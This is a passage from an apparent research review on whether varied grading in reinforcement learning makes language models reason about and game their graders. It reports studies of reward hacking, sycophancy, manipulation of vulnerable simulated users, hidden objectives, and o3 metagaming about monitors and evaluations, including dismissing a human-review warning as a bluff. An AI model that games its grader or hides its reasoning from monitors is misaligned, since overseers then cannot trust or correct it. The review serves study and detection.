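The commenter who raised arithmetic also wanted the model to include the effort of learning, which could help either side. If reward-seeking works everywhere and each local skill works in one place, learning one general skill may take less effort than learning hundreds of local ones. But that effort may still be better spent on the local skill than on thinking about the grader. This objection is strong for hard tasks, since a model that has learned that its grader rewards correct proofs still has to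 be able to write one. It is weaker for quirks such as a preference for summaries and lists, because the model can already write those and only has to learn that the grader rewards them.

A per-rollout penalty for reading the grader also matters less when there are many graders. With a bonus of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.03, reading stops being worthwhile once the habit earns the bonus 85% of the time. With ten graders, every habit reaches that level within the 10,000 episodes. With a thousand, the habits are still at about 11% when the run ends, so reading earns about 0.15 more per rollout throughout.

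Meinke's proposed experiments would also test the many-environment prediction by training copies of a model on different numbers of environments. If the prediction is right, copies trained on more environments should need less initial fine-tuning in reasoning about reward before reward-seeking dominates.

### Trait Selection Decomposition

Meinke also helped develop Trait Selection Decomposition, the framework for measuring why traits become more or less common in training. Teun van der Weij, Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published it on 3 December 2026. They want to replace qualitative arguments about these changes with quantities that researchers can compare and test. They also want to find the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can deal with the cause.

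Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The limit on compute matters because a real run may end before each habit gets all the practice it needs. In Meinke's earlier model, training runs to completion, so each habit eventually gets that practice unless reward-seeking crowds it out.

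If reading transfers between graders with k = 0.1, each episode with another grader counts as a tenth of an episode of practice at reading a given one. When the 10,000 episodes are split evenly among ten graders, the model gets the equivalent of 1,900 episodes of practice at reading each grader and 1,000 at each separate habit. With a thousand graders, it gets about 1,010 for reading and ten for each habit. Going from ten graders to a thousand therefore roughly halves the practice at reading but divides the practice at each habit by a hundred.

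Two related works describe the underlying pressure with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes in a population. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) applies it to features of answers such as formatting and length. To a first approximation, the average amount of a feature f changes by

η × Cov(f, r)

where r is the reward and η grows with the learning rate and the number of training steps. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to score higher. For a trait that a rollout either has or lacks, such as reading the grader, the covariance is q(1 − q) times the reward gap, where q is the share of rollouts with the trait. That is the proportional-growth rule, under which the required number of graders rises slowly as the starting tendency gets rarer.

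Soubki and colleagues tested the same equation on features inside a model during GRPO on school mathematics. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, but features could differ in how much they changed and by what path. A model's early rollouts may therefore be better evidence that reading the grader will become more common than of how common it will become.

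The covariance also explains why variety among graders can matter even if no grader directly rewards reading the grader. A habit that suits one grader in a thousand correlates with reward on only a thousandth of the prompts, while a tendency to work out what each grader rewards can correlate with reward on all of them. But so can any other strategy that works everywhere, and reward-seeking is only one example given in the prediction.

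### A patchwork of separate drives

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a reason to doubt that variety in training must lead to one general motive. In its model, a pattern of computation gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen the pattern. The essay compares this to Bayesian inference, where how well the pattern's behaviour scores is like the evidence and how readily the network forms the pattern is like the prior.

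Several different motives can score equally well. In the essay's main example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes, some of which are wrong, plus a score from a reward model. An agent that seeks reward would pass the wrong tests too and write in a style that the reward model scores highly. A set of separate drives could do the same: one to write code that passes correct tests, another to hard-code answers to wrong ones, and a third to write in the favoured style. Each drive needs to work only in its own situation, and some may not be goals at all, but simple rules such as "close every bracket you open".

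The essay calls such a patchwork a kludge and gives an argument that training would favor a general motive instead. Each time the agent enters a new training environment, it may lack the right drive but still know what would score well. Rollouts in which it acts on this knowledge get higher rewards, so training strengthens whatever general motive led the agent to use it. Something similar happens when a language model learns to predict text. Each passage strengthens the model's memory of that passage and the general patterns that help predict it, but many other passages strengthen the general patterns too.

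The argument assumes that training keeps introducing environments that the patchwork of habits can't yet handle, which may not be true. Developers may use thousands of datasets but only a few ways of scoring, such as one reward model and a set of tests. One drive for each reward function could then be enough. If three reward functions split the 10,000 episodes evenly, each drive gets more than 3,000 of them, however many datasets the prompts come from. Variety is therefore better measured by counting the rules for earning reward that the model can't treat as one.

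The way networks learn could also favor either a general motive or specific habits. A general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than dozens of specific ones, but specific habits are faster to use, since they skip the reasoning, and probably more reliable. The essay adds that a model with a general motive can also use specific habits, and depart from them only when they would serve it badly.

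A mixture of habits and general grader-reading seems quite likely. A model could answer familiar prompts out of habit and work out what the grader rewards only when a prompt is strange. On the training prompts, it would be very hard to distinguish from a model that has only fixed habits, and its written reasoning might rarely mention a grader. We could tell the two apart only by testing them with a grader that is new to them or one that departs from its usual quirk.

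The separate habits also needn't cover every grader. The same essay argues that many current models probably finish training without ever trying some of the tricks that would have earned more reward. If training ends early, the ordinary result may be a model with habits for the most common graders and mediocre answers for the rest, particularly if the model seldom thought about graders at the start.

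### Other motives that lead to reading the grader

Even if variety favours a general motive, that motive need not be a desire for reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motives that reinforcement learning favours for the same reasons. A reward-seeker in the usual sense wants a high reward for the whole episode. Another model might want each action to receive as much reinforcement as possible. These two models behave identically when training gives one reward at the end of an episode, as is standard for language models. A third model might want to influence how the AI behaves once its developers deploy it, and would give up reward to gain that influence.

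Redwood Research does not see reward-seekers as specially favored among these possibilities. All such motives are simple and apply in every context, so training can strengthen them in many situations. A schemer, which seeks influence for a long-term goal, also has a general motive. But it needs the extra thought that reward is only a means to that goal, and this thought may weaken if training never requires it.

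In ordinary training, all of these models benefit from knowing what their grader rewards, so the skill of reading graders can become common whatever the models use it for. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, brief notes on LessWrong, restates Meinke's framework in a way that fits this possibility better than two branches do. In this version, a model may have many motives in each domain. Rewarding the behaviour that one motive produces makes the model better at that behaviour and strengthens that motive at the expense of the others. Both effects then spread to other domains, depending on how similar they are to the first.

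Redwood Research suggests "honest tests" for telling some of these motives apart. Developers would truthfully offer a model control over its own reward and training in an isolated setting. A model that cares only about its present reward would in theory take the offer, while one that wants to remain in use would decline, because developers might not deploy it if it accepted. The test depends on the model believing the offer. A model could also pass or fail whether or not it reads the quirks of particular graders, because the test measures motive.

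### Can task skill or instruction-following do the same job?

A varied training run may require a general ability that has nothing to do with graders. Suppose a developer trains a model on a thousand kinds of mathematics problem and checks every answer with the same program. The model earns reward by the same rule on all of them, and skills such as algebra and checking its work transfer from one kind to another. In Meinke's terms, the direct skills transfer well, so adding more kinds of problem needn't favour reading the grader.

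A general sense of what readers want might help a model predict whether the current grader rewards summaries, though better mathematical skill wouldn't. A model that considers what would help the user will often write a list or define a term, and graders often reward what people prefer. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models and people mostly agreed on lists. Such a model would do worse on quirks that no reader wants, such as a checker that accepts "1/2" but rejects "0.5", or a test with the wrong expected output. Handling many different quirks of that sort is much harder without either a separate habit for each or some idea of what the grader rewards.

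Following instructions is the strongest alternative to reasoning about the grader when developers state what they want. If the prompt gives the grader's preference 90% of the time, a model that follows the prompt, and otherwise relies on a habit with a strength of 10%, earns an average bonus of 0.182. A model that reasons about the grader on every prompt earns 0.17, after subtracting 0.03 for the reasoning. The model that follows instructions also doesn't have to learn each grader separately, because the same skill works for a thousand stated preferences and for new ones.

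A model that follows instructions where they exist and reads the grader only where they don't would earn 0.197. Reading the grader on prompts without instructions therefore still helps, but only by 0.015 per rollout, compared with 0.15 if no prompt gave instructions. Under proportional growth, reading would take ten times as long to spread. It would probably also start behind instruction-following, because developers usually teach a language model to follow instructions before the main reinforcement learning begins. The toy simulations in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* suggest that a behaviour with such a head start tends to increase its lead.

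Following instructions works across different graders only as long as obeying the prompt earns the reward. If a coding prompt forbids hard-coded answers but the tests reward them, an obedient model scores lower than one that has worked out how the tests operate. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* identifies this as a pressure against instruction-following and describes two remedies. Developers can fix the reward so that it matches the instructions. They can also use inoculation prompting, which changes the training instructions to match the reward, for example by permitting hard-coded answers so that an obedient model can earn the full reward.

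## What happens in experiments that vary what is rewarded?

The argument that variety favours reading the grader has so far rested on calculations and simulations. A direct test would train one language model under many recognisable graders with conflicting quirks, then see how it behaves under a new one. A limited search found no experiment from 2026 that trains a model this way. But researchers have separately varied the reliability of a cue, the number of tasks to learn and the opinions of the people who rate the answers.

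### Hints that are sometimes wrong

Soubki and colleagues trained a small (0.5-billion-parameter) language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, such as (36 + 22) × 6. Except in control runs, each prompt included a hint that proposed one of the four options. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each condition had three runs with different random seeds. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight attempts at each question.

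The researchers checked whether the model relied on the hints by asking it each of 512 test questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. They measured how much more often it chose a particular wrong option when the hint proposed that option than when the hint proposed another. A model scores 1 if it always copies the hint and 0 if it ignores hints, even if it is bad at arithmetic or always picks the same letter.

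| Hints right in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random letter, so the models learned to copy the hint only where copying beat guessing. But copying was not the best policy in any condition, because models trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the test questions correctly. Some runs presumably ended in copying because it was quicker to learn than arithmetic. Following a hint increases reward only if the hint is right more often than the model's own answer would be. Here the model's own answers improved during training, so following the hint could increase reward at first and reduce it later.

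The experiment also tested the Price equation, which in its exact form describes any single update. Let s be 1 if an answer has some trait, such as agreeing with the hint, and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the factor by which the update multiplies that answer's probability. The average level of the trait then changes by

ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

The last step works because the probabilities still add up to 1 after the update, so ω averages 1. For example, if 40% of answers agree with the hint and an update multiplies the probability of each of those by 1.2, agreement rises to 48%. The covariance is 0.48 − 1 × 0.40 = 0.08. (If the amount of the trait in a given output can itself change, as with measurements of a network's internal activity, the equation has a second term, E[ωΔs].)

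In every condition, the covariances that Soubki and colleagues estimated added up to within 0.016 of the measured change in hint-following. Close agreement is expected because the equation is an identity. Calculating ω also requires the updated model, so Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them.

The covariance between copying a hint and reward roughly predicts whether copying will spread. It equals q(1 − q) times the reward gap, where q is the share of attempts that copy and the gap is the average reward for copying minus the average reward for doing the arithmetic. Suppose a fifth of the attempts copy a hint that is right 75% of the time, while the rest do the arithmetic and get 40% right. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.056, so copying spreads. If the arithmetic were already 99% accurate, the covariance would be −0.038 and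 copying would fade. But copying may take over before the arithmetic improves. It is then hard to dislodge, because when all eight attempts at a question copy the same hint, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from that question. This may be why runs in the same condition ended so differently.

The hint points to the answer, and the scoring rule was the same throughout, so a model that copies hints has learned nothing about its grader. The result is still relevant to graders because it shows that a convenient cue can displace a better strategy, and that chance can decide whether it does. If a phrase in the prompt usually reveals which grader is scoring, a model might settle early on a habit triggered by that phrase and never learn to work out what the grader rewards. A single training run would be poor evidence of whether models tend to do this, since chance could decide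 the outcome.

### Memorising tasks or working them out

Researchers have measured a threshold like Meinke's critical diversity in a much simpler problem, where they can calculate the best possible answers. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers from scratch on linear regression. Each prompt was a series of 16 examples, each with an input x, made up of eight numbers, and a result y. A hidden list of eight weights w linked the two:

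y = w · x + noise

The transformer had to predict each result from the examples before it. The hidden weights stayed the same within a prompt but changed between prompts. In training, these weights came from a fixed collection of M lists, or tasks, and the researchers varied M.

A transformer can do well on the training tasks by memorising the collection and estimating w as a weighted average of the memorised lists. Each list's weight is proportional to exp(−e/2σ²), where e is the sum of the list's squared errors on the examples so far and σ² is the noise variance. Alternatively, the transformer can use ridge regression, which calculates w from the examples without assuming that w belongs to the collection.

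The two methods give different estimates on new tasks. Suppose there is a single weight, the noise variance is 0.25, and the only two training tasks have weights 1 and 3. A new task then supplies ten examples in which x is 1 and y averages 2.4. The memorising method assigns almost all probability to a weight of 3, because 3 fits much better than 1, while ridge regression estimates 2.34.

The transformers memorised when trained on few tasks, but with enough tasks they used something very close to ridge regression and could handle new ones. Raventós and colleagues located the change by giving the transformers more training on the same tasks. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra training moved them closer to memorising. Above it, the extra training moved them closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would still have given a lower error on the training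 tasks. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks (2,048 and 4,096).

The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks with eight weights to 2¹⁶ with 32. It fell when the researchers used more weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small. The general pattern seems reliable, since *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same shift from memorising to generalising in several other settings, including one that involves drawing balls from urns.

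The hidden weights are a fair stand-in for a grader's preferences, which a language model also has to infer. A model can both memorise and infer. A transformer that has memorised its tasks still infers which of them it has been given, and fails only when the task isn't one of them. Similarly, a language model might infer which familiar grader is present but fail to infer what an unfamiliar one rewards. Tests that use only familiar graders couldn't reveal this failure.

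These numbers don't apply directly to language models trained by reinforcement learning. The transformers learned from correct answers rather than rewards, started with random weights, and saw up to 15 solved examples in each prompt. A language model begins reinforcement learning with some knowledge of graders but rarely sees scored examples before it answers. It could need far fewer than 16,000 graders to learn a general method, or it could fail to learn one from any number of graders because its prompts contain too little evidence.

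### Tasks that change during training

*Temporal Task Diversity* (Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues, 2026) repeated the regression experiment with tasks that changed over time. The earlier point that slow change leads a model to keep overwriting what it has memorised comes from this experiment. In one version, every task drifted by a small random step at each update. In another, new tasks replaced old ones at random moments, so that each place in the collection held 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 tasks during the run.

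Changing the tasks faster lowered the threshold in both versions. With 32 tasks, transformers memorised if the tasks were fixed or drifted slowly, but moved towards ridge regression when Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues made the drift parameter ten times larger. With very few tasks and very fast change, training became unstable.

In many runs, the transformers saw more tasks in total than the threshold for fixed tasks, but still memorised the current ones. This is evidence against the idea that changing the tasks matters because a transformer sees more of them in total.

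Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues consider two other explanations, which their experiment can't separate. One is that only recent variety matters, because a network forgets tasks from long ago. The other is that training favours methods that stay useful when the tasks change, because every update can reinforce them, while the network has to keep relearning whatever is specific to the current tasks. They suggest cycling through a small, fixed pool of tasks, which would make memorising the current tasks unstable without adding new ones.

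Which of these explanations is right matters to a developer who rotates three graders, each with its own quirks, over a long run. If only recent variety matters, the model never gets the variety of more than three graders, and there is little reason to expect it to learn a general way of reading them. If stability matters, a few graders could be enough, as long as the developer switches between them often. On either view, counting all the graders in a long run overstates its variety when each one was used for a long time.

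### A robot hand that identified its simulator

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes an early case of reinforcement learning under varying hidden conditions. OpenAI trained a controller in simulation to make a robot hand manipulate a Rubik's cube. The size and mass of the cube, the strength of gravity and many other properties differed between simulated episodes, over ranges that widened as the controller improved. The controller did not receive the current values, but it had a memory that carried information from one moment to the next.

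The controller got better within each episode. Across 10,000 simulated trials, once it had settled in, it took about 4 seconds to flip the cube, roughly 1.6 seconds less than its first flip took. OpenAI counted only trials that reached 50 flips, so that early failures in difficult simulations couldn't look like learning. When the researchers wiped the controller's memory mid-trial, the next flip took longer and the controller then sped up again. When they changed the physics but left the memory alone, the controller was more likely to drop the cube than after a memory wipe, probably because it acted on what it had learned about the old conditions.

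OpenAI also trained a small separate network to predict from the controller's memory whether the current cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were close to chance at the start of an episode but soon became more than 80% accurate. For the cube's mass, accuracy reached only 50–60%, where 50% is chance. Another controller, which reoriented a plain block, stored more information about mass. OpenAI suggests that this is because it tossed the block around, so the force it needed depended on the mass. If so, training taught the controllers about a hidden property mainly when knowing it changed the best action, and the same condition applies to learning to tell graders apart.

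Wider variety also helped with conditions that were not in the simulator. On the block task, a controller trained for about two weeks with the widening ranges averaged 13.3 successes in a row on the real hand, out of a possible 50, compared with 2.7 for one trained for the same time with ranges the researchers set manually.

The experiment varied the physics, not what counted as success. The controller could also find out about its situation by acting and watching the result, which a chatbot that gives a single answer can't do. A coding agent is more like the robot hand, because it may run tests, read error messages and revise its program many times before the final score. These steps can reveal differences between graders that were hidden at the start, so leaving the grader's identity out of the prompt may not be enough to hide it.

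### Raters whose opinions are in the prompt

Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter the user, may be the most familiar case in which what raters reward varies and the prompt contains evidence about it. If people prefer answers that match their own views, the best-scoring answer to a political question depends on the user's views, which users often reveal in the question.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) gave the original evidence that preference data reward agreeing with the user. It tested which interpretable features of an answer predicted people's choices in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, although the data also rewarded truthfulness. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrowed this finding by checking whether the user's claim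 was valid in three datasets. People preferred somewhat more validating answers on average, but ties were common, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a learned reward makes a model agree more with false claims. They assumed that training reaches its theoretical optimum, which multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales. Here r is the reward and β measures how hard training pushes. If a share p of the original answers agreed with the user, that share changes by

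p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers, m₀ is the average over the others, and Z is the average over all answers. For small β, this is approximately β times the covariance between agreement and reward, so it has the same form as the Price equation.

The formula implies that a model that almost never agrees with false claims at first will change little, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. The direction of the change can also depend on how strongly training optimizes for reward. In an invented example, 30% of answers agree with a false claim. Corrections always score 1, while agreeing answers score 0 nine times out of ten and 5 the rest of the time, so corrections score higher on average. With β = 0.1, agreement falls slightly to 29%. With β = 1, it rises to 71%, because training now strongly favours the few agreeing answers that score 5. In the experiments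 by Shapira and colleagues, reward gaps between agreement and correction were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration.

Whether training increases sycophancy in practice is less clear. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of three open models on three benchmarks. Training on preferences between answers raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In the benchmark most relevant to varying raters, users describe their background and beliefs, then ask which of two positions the model supports. The table shows how often the model took the user's side.

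| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

These models learned preferences through methods such as direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of existing answers and uses no grader to score new ones. The results are therefore stronger evidence about preference data than about reinforcement learning with a reward model. OLMo's largest rise came later, in a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. That stage presumably did not reward agreement with a user's politics, so the agreement may have increased because it accompanied something that was rewarded. But OLMo's scores on the other two benchmarks changed much less in that stage, by +4.1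 and −1.1 points.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites contrary evidence from a study of 17 models, in which alignment training increased sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tested fewer models but could compare each with its own earlier versions, which is a better way to identify where the behaviour came from.

Even if raters did cause sycophancy, that would not show that models read their graders. A model can satisfy every rater who likes agreement, whatever that rater believes, with the single habit of agreeing with the opinion in the prompt. The number of opinions among raters is therefore a poor measure of how varied the grading is, just as the number of datasets is when a few scoring rules cover them all.

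### Raters who want different things

The rule "agree with everyone" stops working if some raters want agreement and others don't. Williams, Carroll and colleagues came closest to training one model with conflicting raters it could tell apart in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. A minority gave good feedback if the chatbot encouraged them, while the rest preferred sound advice. The prompt described each user's background, which suggested either that they depended on the chatbot and were easily convinced or that they made their own decisions.

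The model learned to encourage vulnerable users and to behave normally with everyone else, even when vulnerable users were only 2% of the total. This is surprising because telling the two groups apart adds little reward on average. Suppose the response a user prefers earns b and the other earns −b. Giving everyone sound advice then earns 0.96b on average, and perfect knowledge of the user adds only 0.04b. A cue to the user's group has to be more than 98% accurate to improve on giving everyone sound advice. So either the background descriptions were extremely informative or the rewards were lopsided. In conversations with vulnerable users, though, the incentive is large, because getting good rather than bad feedback depends entirely on recognising them.

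This is good evidence that visible conflict between raters can produce different behaviour for each kind of rater, even when one kind is rare. It doesn't establish how the model did this, because recognising a description of a dependent person and responding with encouragement could be a cue-triggered habit. Williams and colleagues also gave the trained models a private scratchpad and read their reasoning. Some of it was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but most noticeably, the models found justifications for whatever training had rewarded. The models had not used written reasoning during training, so the scratchpad may reveal little about what produced the behaviour.

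The trained models often scored no worse than the original models on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A test that includes only ordinary users would miss behaviour aimed at one user in fifty.

Three works from 2026 cover other parts of the missing experiment. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the hidden version, in which training averages contradictory reward functions. Ordinary policy-gradient training then teaches the model nothing because the opposing rewards cancel, as they do for two hidden graders with equal shares. One experiment used four reward functions that each accepted only correct answers of a certain length, but it was meant to make the model's answers more diverse, not to have the model identify which function applied.

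*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) adapts GRPO to people with different tastes. Two language-model judges preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained with ordinary GRPO in 50–56% of comparisons on one dataset and 67–75% on another. These win rates measure answer quality, and the model could have achieved them either by inferring users' tastes or by learning a habit for each kind of user.

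The scoring method in *APM* (2026), a benchmark for adapting style to a user, could be used to vary what is rewarded. To choose a judge, *APM* scored the same answers twice, once for following a principle of style and once for avoiding it. A good judge's two scores should add up to about the same total every time and move in opposite directions. Such a judge could serve as two graders with opposite preferences. With ten principles, it could serve as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 graders, each rewarding a different combination of principles followed and avoided. The model would only have to follow instructions if the prompt listed the grader's preferences, but would have to infer them if the prompt showed just a few answers with that grader's scores, much as the transformers inferred the hidden weights. A researcher could then vary the number of graders in training and test the model on combinations it had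 not seen.

### Many quirks in one grader

Reading the grader may help a model even when there is only one grader, if that grader has enough quirks. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues built such a model so that investigators could practise finding its secret aim. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the model acquired 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then learned to hide them through further training. One belief was that reward models rate recipes higher for including chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Another was that they penalise a certain feature of code in the programming language Kotlin.

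Marks and colleagues trained the model to exploit some of these supposed preferences but left others out of training. The model also acted on preferences it had never been rewarded for satisfying. *Diff Mining* found a trace of this by comparing the fine-tuned model's next-word predictions with those of a reference model. Colour words stood out on Spanish text, which matches a held-out belief that reward models favour Spanish answers that mention a colour. This trace is weak evidence on its own, because learning about the belief could have been enough to make colour words more likely.

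Identifying the grader doesn't help here, because there is only one kind and its supposed preferences never change. But each preference matters only for some tasks, so no single habit satisfies them all. The model can learn 52 separate habits, or it can learn to work out what reward models favor in the kind of answer it is writing. General and local skills compete here too, but the local skills are tied to quirks instead of graders.

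If 10,000 episodes cover 52 quirks equally, each habit gets about 192 of them. By the same arithmetic, a habit that starts at 10% and gains 0.01 in log-odds per episode ends at about 43%. If practice at consulting beliefs about the grader transfers between quirks at a rate of 0.1, that skill gets the equivalent of about 1,170 episodes for each quirk. When a constant grader has many narrow quirks, rather than just rewarding summaries, training can therefore favour a model of the grader. Separate habits don't help on a held-out quirk, because the model has had no practice with it.

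These results depend on the model already having beliefs about the grader. Marks and colleagues taught it the list of quirks before training it to exploit them, so it only had to learn to act on what it knew. Otherwise, rewards for chocolate in recipes would give it no reason to put colours in Spanish answers. The experiment is strong evidence that a model trained to act on some of its beliefs about a grader can start acting on others, but much weaker evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning would create those beliefs.

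Højmark and colleagues found something similar when they gave models new beliefs about graders. They compared an ordinary version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with one trained to hack its rewards. The average shift in behaviour towards what the grader supposedly wanted was 33% for the ordinary model and 86% for the reward-hacking one. Training the model to hack rewards thus made it much more responsive to beliefs about the grader, but here too the researchers had supplied those beliefs.

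Ordinary training does not give the model such a list. Pretraining covers only the well-known quirks, and by the time a model had seen enough rewards to form a belief about any other quirk, those rewards might already have taught it the corresponding habit.

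## Has reasoning about graders grown in large training runs, and is variety the cause?

Several large models have come to reason more about graders during reinforcement learning, although nobody first taught them what graders like. It is much less clear whether varied graders caused this. No study has changed only the number of graders in a large run, so the case for variety depends on comparing runs that differ in many ways.

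### Metagaming in o3

The fullest record concerns o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI studied a part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. It compared checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in the run.

Some of the tests were alignment evaluations, which check whether a model will lie or break a rule when doing so would help it. The share of attempts in which the model wrote that it seemed to be in such an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no alignment environments. The model never wrote this on hard engineering tasks, but metagaming more broadly, which includes reasoning about scores, hidden checks and monitors, rose on both those tasks and the alignment evaluations. Later OpenAI training runs have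 shown a similar rise.

The broader measure captures something closer to reading the grader. In one evaluation, the model, given an impossible programming task, considered which hidden tests might run after submission and whether they would catch its workaround. The measure also counts attempts in which the model thinks about a monitor and then ignores it, so it overstates how often such thoughts guide behaviour.

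A model that writes more will mention everything more often, including graders. OpenAI checked whether this explained the rise in metagaming, using an evaluation in which the model can falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Metagaming rose steadily there while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise.

In another evaluation, the model is told that it is being tested and that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment. OpenAI also ran a version in which scoring below the threshold would block it. As training went on, the model reasoned more about the evaluation when a high score would block deployment, but not when a low score would. A verbal tic, like the goblins, should have spread to both versions, since they differ by little more than a word. The growth also fits the idea that thinking about grading helps only where it can change the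 best answer, because a model trying to get deployed faces a dilemma only when high scores count against it. This is weak support, though, since the model earned no training reward on these questions and a dilemma may just give it more to write about.

Written reasoning about graders increased during training, but the model's behaviour did not clearly change with it. In an evaluation where the model can misreport its answers to a safety board, it reasoned about a growing range of things that might earn reward, yet it misbehaved about as often at the end of training as at the start. Some of this reasoning may not have affected what the model did.

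Counting written mentions is also unreliable. Late in training, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was judging it, which OpenAI noticed only by reading many transcripts. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in the log evaluation but rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the question set. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the fall in the log evaluation meant that the model had stopped thinking about oversight or just stopped writing about it.

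### A reward hint that contradicts the instruction

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reduces the problem to a choice between two kinds of number. The model is instructed to output one kind, but a hint elsewhere in the prompt indicates that an odd number would earn the reward. The post compares the share of odd answers, called the gaming rate, across an early checkpoint, a late checkpoint and the released o3.

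The wording of the instruction greatly affected how much the models gamed, but the late checkpoint gamed more than both the early checkpoint and the released model under every wording. Some gaming persisted even when the prompt stated emphatically that following the hint would be misaligned and unwanted.

Renaming the hint gives some evidence that the late checkpoint was responding to what the label meant. Over training, the model increasingly followed hints labelled "score" or "grade", but it didn't follow a hint labelled "cost" or "loss". The small arithmetic models that Soubki and colleagues trained copied hints whether or not they were right, and a model with a similar habit would have followed a hint labelled "cost" as readily as one labelled "reward".

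The post also encoded the hint in brainfuck, a programming language that uses only a few punctuation marks and is very hard to read. By the end of the capabilities training, the model could decode the hint purely by reasoning, and then followed it. The prompt no longer contained the word "reward", so that word could have triggered a habit only after the model had written out the decoded hint. But a simple habit wouldn't explain why the model put so much effort into decoding it.

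Warning in the prompt that a human would read the reasoning behind any violation had only a limited effect. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint, in some cases after reasoning that the warning was a bluff.

The environment shows whether a model tends to follow the reward or the instruction when the two conflict. It doesn't test whether the model can work out an unstated preference, because the hint states the preference. The released o3's lower gaming rate also doesn't show that safety training removed the inclination to game. One participant in the discussion below the post argued that o3 holds back here largely because it recognises an alignment test.

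### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model with only a fixed habit shouldn't change its behaviour when it learns something new about its grader. Højmark and colleagues based their measurement on this expectation.

The researchers start with two copies of the same checkpoint and a choice that has no right answer, such as whether to build a Python list with a comprehension (a compact expression) or an ordinary loop. They then train each copy on thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, all set in the same fictional world. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, while in the other's these preferences are reversed. Finally, both copies write code, and the researchers compare how often each uses comprehensions.

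If a model has a fixed habit of using comprehensions 70% of the time, both copies should still do so, and the gap between them is zero. If the model follows its grader, the rates might be 90% and 30%, a gap of +60 points. If it follows users, the rates swap and the gap is −60 points. Any effect the documents have equally on both copies, such as making comprehensions more familiar, cancels out.

Describing the grader alone would not be enough. A model that learned its grader liked comprehensions might infer that users did too, and write them to be helpful. In a similar case from early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions.

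Højmark and colleagues describe the preferences in training documents because models can recognise a preference stated in a prompt as a test. In one such case, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. The documents never describe an AI system acting on the preferences, because the model could then simply imitate that system.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target each time. The grader-pleasing version, for example, had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour when the documents set the grader against users. Across four sets of tasks, the method was nearly always right, but the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader on three. The original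 gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way, and the training to please users had been the least effective. The method is therefore safer for comparing versions of one model than for judging a single version. The check is also limited because a small amount of fine-tuning may teach a model to please someone in a shallower way than a long training run would.

### The grader's growing influence on o3

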